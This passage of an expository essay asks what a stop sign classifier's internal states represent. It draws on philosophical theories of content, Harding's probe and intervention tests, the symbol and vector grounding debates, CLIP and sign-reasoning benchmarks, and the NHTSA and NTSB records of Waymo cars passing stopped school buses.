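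Shea accepts much of the argument but fits its parts together differently. His theory begins with a *task function*, something a system does reliably and that a process such as natural selection or learning with feedback has stabilised. According to the philosopher Frances Egan, who summarises the theory in order to criticise it, an internal state represents something if it meets two further conditions. It must stand in an exploitable relation to features of the environment that matter for the task, and the system must process it in a way that is crucial to the task. The relation can be a correlation or a structural correspondence, like that between a map and a town.

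Shea chooses between correlations by asking which one directly explains success on the task. If the task is to find stop signs, the correlation between S and red octagons helps only because red octagons are usually stop signs, which favours reading S as "stop sign". But if the task is to match labels, the same reasoning favours "labelled 'stop sign'", so Shea's theory doesn't remove the difficulty about the labellers.

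Other accounts put less weight on the history of the particular state. On *conceptual role* theories, content depends on how a state interacts with other states. A state that only raises one of 43 class scores has a very limited role, so it would have little content. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that philosophers of AI have neglected *externalism*, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker, such as how other people use a word. A person who recognises elms badly can still refer to elms, because other people settle what the word "elm" means. In the same way, a network's answer "stop sign" might refer to stop signs even if the network responds only to red octagons. The network's connection with the labellers would then help give the answer its meaning, but this view applies more naturally to the network's answers than to S.

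*Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, reports that three people from Rutgers University called it accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. But the post's author thinks Dretske, Millikan and Fodor made important progress, even though they didn't solve every problem. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to deal with cases like the frog and reports a consensus that none is convincing, then offers another. If nobody has solved the problem, the fourth premise fails as it stands, and the most we can say is that S represents something like stop signs.

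### Harding's three tests

Harding takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and turns each into an experiment, without trying to settle which theory of representation is correct. Her examples are language models, but the experiments also suit a stop sign classifier.

| Condition | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about a property | Train a probe for the property | The probe is accurate on new pictures |
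| Use: the network uses that information for its task | Make the property harder to read from the activations, and leave other properties alone | Correct answers get worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property | On a misread picture, change the activations to fit the property the object really has | The answer improves |

The probe also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the property, because its average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains when we know the activations. If the initial uncertainty is 1 bit and the probe's average loss on new pictures is 0.4 bits, the activations carry at least 0.6 bits of information about the property.

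For the other two tests, suppose that a late layer has one unit for "octagonal" and one for "red", each normally 0 or 1, and that the "stop sign" score is

4 × octagonal + 4 × red − 6

An ordinary stop sign has a score of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. To test whether the network uses "octagonal", we set it to 0.5, so that a probe can no longer use it to determine whether the sign is octagonal. The score falls to 0 and the probability to 0.5. If leaves hide part of a stop sign and "octagonal" is 0, the score is −2 and the probability is 0.12. Changing "octagonal" to 1 raises the probability to 0.88. The network therefore gave the wrong answer because "octagonal" was 0 for an octagonal sign.

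Harding adds two safeguards. First, the network's answers have to change in a way that makes sense for the property. If removing "octagonal" makes the network confuse stop signs with no-entry signs, that is evidence that it uses the property. If the network starts labelling all kinds of signs as speed limits, the intervention has probably damaged something else. Second, since nobody knows exactly how later layers read the activations, the intervention should affect every plausible probe for the property and leave probes for other properties almost unaffected. In practice, researchers can test only a sample of each kind of probe.

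Existing road sign experiments cover these conditions unevenly. Dankworth and colleagues trained probes for "red", "octagonal" and "STOP", which is relevant to the information condition. Hadad and colleagues removed filters, which is relevant to the use condition, but those filters didn't correspond to named properties. No published study appears to test misrepresentation in a stop sign classifier. Żukowska and colleagues came close when they reduced the influence of written words on OpenCLIP and its answers improved. However, the words were in the pictures, so the states that carried them were not wrong, and the problem was that later processing gave the words too much influence.

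The same distinction applies to the stop sign with stickers. S misrepresented the sign if it was low for that picture and raising it restores the answer "stop". If S was high but the evidence for "speed limit 45" outweighed it, S represented the sign correctly and the error arose elsewhere. Eykholt and colleagues found that "stop" usually came second, which would fit either a weakened S or a high S that was outweighed, so S would have to be measured to tell which occurred.

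Some philosophers doubt that the third condition, misrepresentation, belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* holds that a theory of content has to allow for the possibility of error, but doesn't treat that possibility as part of what fixes the content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports keeping the condition with an example. One part of a small network carries information about whether two inputs are the same. For one pair of different inputs, that part is in the state for "same", which helps explain why the network gives the wrong answer. Even if misrepresentation isn't strictly a condition, looking for it can help to locate a fault.

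### Four test cases

The theories agree about most ordinary pictures, so the table applies four approaches to unusual cases, which are more informative. Philosophers devised most of these approaches with animals in mind, and the results for road signs are therefore extrapolations.

| Case | Present correlation | Millikan | Neander | Harding's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every octagon is red | "Octagonal" and "red octagonal" tie | Tie | Whichever property S responds to | Tie, unless artificial pictures separate them |
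| The weights arose by chance | S represents | S represents nothing | S represents nothing | S passes if someone specifies a task |
| A stop sign on an advertisement | S is right | S is wrong if its job is to make cars stop | S is right about how the sign looks | Depends on the task |
| The state responds only to the pole | Pole | Stop sign | Pole | Pole, once pictures separate it from the sign |

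In a world where every octagon is red, any state that correlates with octagons correlates equally with red octagons. The network above and another whose score is 4 × octagonal − 2 would give the same answers to every photograph from that world, yes to red octagons and no to everything else. But if both are shown an artificial picture of a blue octagon, the first gives it a probability of 0.12 and answers no, while the second gives it 0.88 and answers yes.

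This shows what the networks respond to, but responses determine what a network represents only on some theories. On Millikan's theory, content depends on past successes, all of which involved red octagons. Harding allows that when two properties always occur together in training, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them a network represents. The German benchmark comes close to this case, so a claim that a network trained on it represents octagons needs support from tests with altered or artificial signs.

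Suppose a random number generator produces a file identical to a trained network's weights. (For a file the size of ResNet-50's, the odds against this are about 2 to the power of 818 million to one.) The two networks have the same activations for every picture, so no probe or intervention can distinguish them. But on Millikan's and Neander's theories, the second network's states have no functions and can't be wrong about anything, because nothing selected its weights.

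This is a version of the *Swampman* thought experiment, in which an exact copy of a person comes into existence by accident. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not have settled content at first. It could acquire content later, as learning stabilised its behaviour. The chance network might acquire content in the same way if further training preserved its successes.

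It may seem absurd that one of two identical files represents stop signs and the other doesn't. But history matters to some kinds of representation. A photograph of Judy is not a photograph of her identical twin Trudy, even if nobody could tell from the print, because Judy was the one in front of the camera. An engineer who only wants to predict the network's answers can ignore the difference. It matters for explaining them, since the first network succeeds because it learned from stop signs, and the second succeeds by luck. (Downloading a trained network is not a chance process, so the copy inherits its history.)

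A life-size photograph of a stop sign in an advertisement on the side of a bus raises S as much as a real sign does. This is an error if S represents stop signs, but not if it represents things that look like stop signs. Appealing to normal conditions doesn't help decide which of these S represents, because the bus may be in perfect light. The training labels might help, but people may have labelled pictured signs "stop sign" too, and COCO's labellers were naming objects in photographs, not giving instructions to drivers.

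Lowering S would make the answer better or worse depending on what we wanted the network to do. The response is correct for a company that counts stop signs in advertisements but wrong for a carmaker, which would need to add counterexamples or other information, such as whether the sign is moving with a bus. This dependence arises because Harding defines representation relative to a task that the researcher chooses. *Representation in large language models* objects that a general theory should avoid such relativity.

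Suppose that every stop sign in a training set stands on a grey pole and nothing else does, and that the network develops a state that responds only to the pole. The state varies with stop signs, later layers use it, and training kept it because it helped the network find them. All three conditions in the argument hold, so the fourth premise implies that the state represents stop signs, even though the face of the sign doesn't affect it.

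Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to reject the fourth premise or add to it. One could require the state to respond to the thing itself and not just to something that accompanies it, which is roughly Neander's approach. Millikan's supporters can accept the result, and argue that a network can use poles to find stop signs just as the bacterium uses magnetism to find low-oxygen water. Shea's theory seems to support the same result, because the pole contributes to success only through its connection with the sign.

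Suppose we collect 200 new pictures, 50 for each combination of sign or no sign and pole or no pole. In these pictures, the state carries 1 bit of information about poles and none about signs. A theory based on present correlation implies that the state now represents only poles, while a historical theory implies that it still represents stop signs but has become very unreliable.

Whether the state represents stop signs or poles affects how we diagnose the error when the network labels a bare pole "stop sign". If the state represents stop signs, it is wrong, and the fault lies in the earlier layers that produce it. If it represents poles, it is correct, but the later weights wrongly convert it into a "stop sign" output. Reducing those weights would stop the false alarms, but it wouldn't help the network detect a stop sign on a school bus, which requires features in the earlier layers that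 respond to the sign itself.

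## From recognising the sign to knowing what it commands

A state that responds to the face of a stop sign without error might still have no connection with stopping. Someone who has passed a driving test recognises a stop sign, connects it with the word "stop" and the act of stopping, and knows the rule, including when it doesn't apply. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A four-year-old in the back seat may spot every stop sign and shout "stop!" without knowing which cars have to obey it. A visitor to Japan may recognise the red triangle from yesterday's drive without knowing that it means stop.

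### Swapping the class numbers

In COCO's list, stop signs are class 11 and fire hydrants are class 10. If we swap the two numbers in every label before training, the network learns just as well. To see why, suppose we also swap the starting weights of the two corresponding rows in the final layer. Row 10 then gets exactly the updates that row 11 would have got, and the error signals to earlier layers stay the same. After training, the network differs from one trained on the original labels only in the order of those two rows.

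Nothing about the number 11 itself means "stop". The words come from a separate list that matches numbers to names for people to read. If someone swaps "stop sign" and "fire hydrant" in that list after training, the program labels every stop sign it recognises as a fire hydrant, although no parameter has changed.

We can make the same argument about the rule. If a government decided tomorrow that a red octagon marked STOP meant "no parking", every cropped picture and every class number in the training set could stay as it was, and training would produce the same network. (Pictures of whole streets are different, because they may show cars waiting at the line.)

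The number a network gives as its answer is arbitrary, but it could still have meaning, because words are arbitrary too. STOP and ARRÊT look nothing alike, yet they give drivers the same instruction because people use them in the same way. Whether the number has meaning depends on what else it is connected to, and in a classifier it is connected only to pictures.

### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

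Stevan Harnad raised a similar difficulty in 1990 about older AI programs, which worked with written symbols and explicit rules. He asked how a program's symbols could mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people who interpret them, and called this the *symbol grounding problem*. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up the character for "stop" leads only to more characters, never to a car coming to a halt.

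Harnad thought the problem could be solved by combining symbols with neural networks. A network would connect some symbols directly to what a camera picks up, and the other symbols would get their meaning from descriptions. For example, a system that could recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". A stop sign classifier looks like one of the components he had in mind, but it connects its symbol only to the way stop signs look. To learn from the description "a sign at which drivers must stop", a system would also need to ground "stop", which names an act, and "must", which names nothing visible. A car could connect "stop" to its brakes, but it is much harder to say what would ground "must".

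John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, is a more sweeping objection. A man who can't read Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes back good answers by matching shapes according to the rules. If someone asks what a driver has to do at a red octagon, he returns the characters for "stop completely" without knowing that they have anything to do with driving. Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules wouldn't understand anything either.

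As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, Searle's argument was about understanding, which he left unexplained, and he meant it to apply to every kind of AI, including neural networks. Harnad asked only whether symbols could have meaning of their own, regardless of whether the system understood them.

The *systems reply* to Searle is that the man is only one part of the room, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think this begs the question, since the memorised program might be a second system that understands Chinese without the man noticing. Another reply is based on a hypothetical program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker. Searle thought this would copy the structure of the brain's activity but leave out whatever produces understanding.

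The *robot reply*, the one most relevant to cars, adds cameras and wheels to the room, so that a stop sign in the street causes a certain symbol and the symbol makes the wheels stop. Searle answered that the cameras would only send the man more shapes he couldn't read. People who accept the reply think the right connections with the world are enough for meaning, and Searle denied this. Experiments can show which connections a car has, but not whether they are enough for meaning.

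### Signals that describe and direct

Some signals both convey a fact and prompt an action. Ruth Millikan named them *pushmi-pullyu representations* in 1995, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen makes her food call, she tells her chicks that there is food and brings them to it. The chicks don't have to work out what to do from the fact that there is food.

A stop sign on a pole both marks a place where drivers have to stop and directs them to stop there. A classifier's "stop sign" output only describes, because no action follows from it. If engineers connected the output directly to a car's brakes and kept that connection because it made the car stop where it should, the output would plausibly both describe and direct on Millikan's theory.

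But such a car would have only a reflex and would brake for every octagon in view. To allow for exceptions, the car needs a state that only describes the sign, which it can combine with other information before deciding what to do. Millikan considered it more advanced to keep descriptions and directions separate. So connecting the output directly to the brakes links it to stopping but doesn't give the car the rule.

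### Training on pictures with captions

Networks that train on pictures and text together replace the class number with words. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for pictures and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector of length 1. In each training step, CLIP takes N pictures with their captions and compares every picture with every caption:

sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ) / τ

Here uᵢ is the vector of picture i, vⱼ is the vector of caption j, and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences count. The loss for each picture is the same as a classifier's, with the N captions in place of the classes. CLIP does the same for each caption over all the pictures, and averages the results:

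L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log(e^sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ e^sᵢⱼ) + log(e^sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼᵢ)]

Suppose there are two picture-caption pairs. The dot product of a stop sign picture with its own caption, "a stop sign in the snow", is 0.30, and with the other caption, "a fire hydrant", it is 0.20. Dividing by a τ of 0.05 gives scores of 6 and 4, so the right caption has a probability of 0.88 and adds 0.13 to the sum. Training turns the picture's vector towards its own caption and away from the other one. To classify a new picture, the model compares its vector with those of short texts such as "a photo of a stop sign" and picks the closest.

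Words have connections that the number 11 lacks. For example, CLIP's text network uses the same parameters for "stop" in "stop sign", "bus stop" and "police stop a car". But the swapping argument still applies on a larger scale. If we replaced every word in the captions with an invented one, always using the same replacement for the same word, CLIP would learn equally well. So whatever it learns about the word "stop" has to come from the pictures and the other words that accompany it. Captions mostly describe what is visible and rarely add that drivers have to stop at a stop sign, so CLIP may have learned what stop signs are called but little about what they require. A language model trained on traffic laws and driving manuals has far more information about what they require.

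### Units that respond to a thing and its name

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI reported that some units in CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". These images share almost no shapes or colours, so the unit can't be responding to one visible pattern. Instead, it responds to things that captions describe in similar words.

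That falls short of knowing what the word means. When the same researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod. A person who can read knows that the label is separate from the fruit. The earlier experiment in which large text misled OpenCLIP also suggests that the network links a word with the thing it names but often fails to tell a picture of one from a picture of the other.

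Stop signs are an especially poor test of such units because the word is printed on the sign. A unit that responds both to stop signs and to the word "stop" on a plain card may only be detecting the letters. To check, one could show it a stop sign with the lettering painted over, or Israel's stop sign, which has a raised hand. If it also responded to a police officer holding up a palm, or to cars waiting at a red light, it would seem to represent something like the idea of stopping, or at least what stopping looks like.

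### Grounding for vectors

Neural networks compute with vectors and not with written symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's question applies to them as well. They call this version the *vector grounding problem*, and they complain that researchers use "grounding" for five different things. Applied to stop signs, the five are roughly these:

- *Referential* grounding connects an internal state with stop signs themselves.
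- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it with seeing and braking.
- *Relational* grounding connects it with other words, such as "junction" and "yield".
- *Communicative* grounding is the shared understanding that lets two people in a car both know which sign they are talking about.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects it with a store of facts, such as a database of traffic laws.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem is about referential grounding. The Chinese dictionary, after all, supplies plenty of relations between words.

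They answer that a state can refer to something in the world if it has the right causal history, much as in the theories of function discussed earlier. They think some language models meet this condition, particularly those trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and an algorithm makes the preferred ones more likely. Suppose a model gives two answers about stop signs, "slow down and carry on if it's clear" and "stop completely". If people prefer the second because it is true, then a fact about traffic has helped shape the model's parameters.

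It follows that a model trained only on text could refer to stop signs, and that pictures alone aren't enough for a model to do so. CLIP is trained to match image files with captions, so it could succeed by learning only how these two kinds of data go together. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they aren't claiming these models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects to this restriction, and asks what successful grounding is good for if it isn't evidence of understanding. The objection challenges the importance of their conclusion more than its truth. They reply in advance that grounding may be a crucial step towards understanding, though probably not enough by itself. The objection has some force for road signs,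 because a model's states could refer to stop signs even if the model had the rule completely wrong.

Human feedback raises the same problem as the labelling did, because raters reward answers that seem right to them. Raters who have never driven in Japan may reward a confident mistake about Japanese signs, so the training may select for agreement with the raters instead of accuracy about roads.

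### Tests of whether models know what signs mean

Some tests of vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce or compare text, measure only whether the models can name a sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares CLIP with three other models, including LLaVA, which contains a full language model and may well have learned traffic rules from its training text. But in the test, LLaVA only writes the name of the sign's class, which a program checks against a list. Even a perfect score would show only that LLaVA can name signs, which is all the classifiers' scores on the German benchmark show.

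*DriveQA* (2025) is closer to a driver's theory test, with questions about both rules and signs. For the sign questions, the wrong answers come from the same category of sign as the right one, so a model can't succeed by recognising the category alone. Accuracy fell on the harder questions, even for GPT-4o, though that model dates from 2024 and newer ones may do better. Training on the questions improved models' results on driving tasks with real pictures.

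In *SignReasoner*, Wang, Lin and Zhao (2026) collected 195 complicated Chinese signs with lane arrows, times, place names and restrictions, and tested models on them in two ways. In one test, the model described the sign in words, and people marked the description correct only if it covered every element and explained the sign's purpose. In the other, the model filled in a structured list, with entries such as the vehicle type and the hours, and a program checked each entry.

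The researchers then trained two of the smaller models on 726 signs. The models learned to break a sign into blocks, each with one of four functions: directions, lanes, notices or construction. The models first described the sign and then listed its blocks. The last stage of training rewarded the models for lists that needed few changes to match the correct one.

| Model | Descriptions correct | Lists correct |
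|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 68.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.3% | 37.9% |
| Pangu-MM-7B | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on signs | 73.2% | 84.1% |
| Pangu-MM-7B, trained on signs | 80.0% | 84.1% |

The training made small models better than models about ten times their size. Nearly all of the gain came before the last stage, which added one or two correct lists out of 195.

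In one published example, a sign on Zhongshan Road bans all lorries from 6:00 to 22:00, and lorries of 1.5 tonnes or more from 22:00 to 6:00. The untrained Qwen model listed the two bans as a single rule for vehicles of 1.5 tonnes or more, which would wrongly allow a one-tonne lorry to use the road at noon. The trained model described both bans correctly. So it had got better at working out when a rule applies, at least where the conditions are written on the sign.

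Wang and colleagues mention "stop" as an example of the simple signs that existing systems already classify successfully. But the sign doesn't show that a driver must stop even when the road is empty, where to stop, or who may go next. A model that reads complicated signs well therefore doesn't necessarily know the rule for a simple one. All the pictures were also cropped around the sign, which removed the lanes and the traffic.

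In *Reasoning to Regulate*, Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026) study signs in their surroundings, using MapDR, a dataset that links the rules on each sign to the lanes they govern. They argue that understanding a rule takes reasoning as well as recognition. They trained models to write out the reasoning steps that connect a sign to a lane, and report that this significantly improved accuracy.

### What a car does with a recognised sign

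A correct description may not change how a car drives. *Vision and Language* (2026) notes that tests of this kind usually check whether a model describes a traffic scene correctly or reasons consistently, not whether doing so leads to safer braking or yielding.

In many cars on sale, sign recognition does not have to affect the brakes. *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* (Menon, 2026) describes a system that reads signs through a camera behind the windscreen and relays the information to the driver on the instrument panel or another display. If a system does only this, the driver has to connect the sign with stopping. In the earlier attacks on commercial cars, success was measured by what appeared on the display, so those attacks tested only recognition.

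In a driverless car, the software has to connect the sign to the act of stopping. Engineers can write this rule into the part that plans the car's path, so that when a stop sign is detected, the car must stop at a set line. Or a network can learn from recordings of human driving that cars slow down near red octagons. This brings back the problem of the missing no-entry sign, because if drivers in the recordings always stop at junctions with stop signs, the network can learn to stop at junctions instead of at the signs.

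When a driving model produces written reasoning, the reasoning and the planned path can depend on partly different units, as in Alpamayo. What the model has learned for one may not fully agree with what it has learned for the other, so a correct sentence about a stop sign is weak evidence that the car will stop.

### When a stop sign doesn't apply

In each of the following cases, a detector correctly reports a stop sign, but whether the car has to stop depends on something else.

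| Case | Does this car have to stop? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| A lorry ahead is carrying stop signs to a building site | No | The signs move with the lorry |
| A plate under the sign reads "except right turn" | Only if it isn't turning right | The plate, and the car's own route |
| A school bus has its stop arm folded | Not because of the arm | The position of the arm, and the lights |
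| A school bus has its stop arm extended | Usually yes, until the arm folds back | The lights, the layout of the road, and time |

A sign lying on a lorry is hard for a classifier that works on single pictures. In one frame, it may look much like a tilted sign beside the road, and the difference shows up only over time. A driver also knows what lorries are for and that a sign doesn't count until somebody puts it up.

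When a stop sign has an "except right turn" plate, two cars at the same line can receive the same picture, but only a car that isn't turning right has to stop. A network cannot learn this exception from pictures labelled "must stop" and "needn't stop" alone. Its input must also include the planned route, because the correct label depends on where the car is going.

### Waymo and the school buses

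American school buses have a stop sign on a hinged arm, which the bus driver swings out while children get on or off and red lights flash. Other drivers have to wait until the arm folds back, whereas at a junction they can stop and then go when the way is clear. A self-driving car that treated the arm as an ordinary stop sign would stop and then leave too early.

Several incidents with Waymo's driverless taxis followed this sequence, although Waymo gives a different reason for it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened an investigation in October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta on 22 September that prompted it. The taxi came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it, near children getting off, and past the extended arm.

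The Austin school district documented 19 incidents of Waymo taxis passing stopped school buses, and asked the company to suspend its service while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had suspended the service, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall.

Waymo filed a recall report on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software is designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved off because the software calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle. The fault began with an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo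 installed a fix to stop the system from treating making room as more important than staying still for a bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

If that account is right, these cars had recognised enough to stop, and then wrongly followed their rule about blocking traffic instead of their rule about buses. In that case, a better stop sign detector wouldn't have helped. But the account is Waymo's own, and stopping for a bus doesn't prove that the software had detected the arm. The cars might have stopped because something large was in the way.

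*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a different kind of incident after the fix. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that had its red lights flashing and two arms extended. The car sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it.

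The software asked the right question, since the duty to stop depends on whether the signals are active. So some part of the system connected the signals to the rule. But the system didn't get a reliable answer about the signals, because the person got it wrong, even in clear daylight. It isn't yet known how confident the software was before it asked, and the agency hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

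The counts kept rising after the recall. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 incidents in Austin by late January, some after the update, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. Waymo's safety chief responded that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. The company also told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on various light patterns and conditions. It may have done so because recognising the signals was part of the problem, but it could equally have been taking a precaution.

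In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry to determine whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

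The cars' internal records could help distinguish the possible causes. If the software had registered an extended arm when a car moved off, the fault was in how it applied the rule, and training it on more pictures of school buses wouldn't fix that. If it had registered the arm as folded or the lights as off, it applied the rule correctly to a false description of the scene, and changing its priorities wouldn't help.
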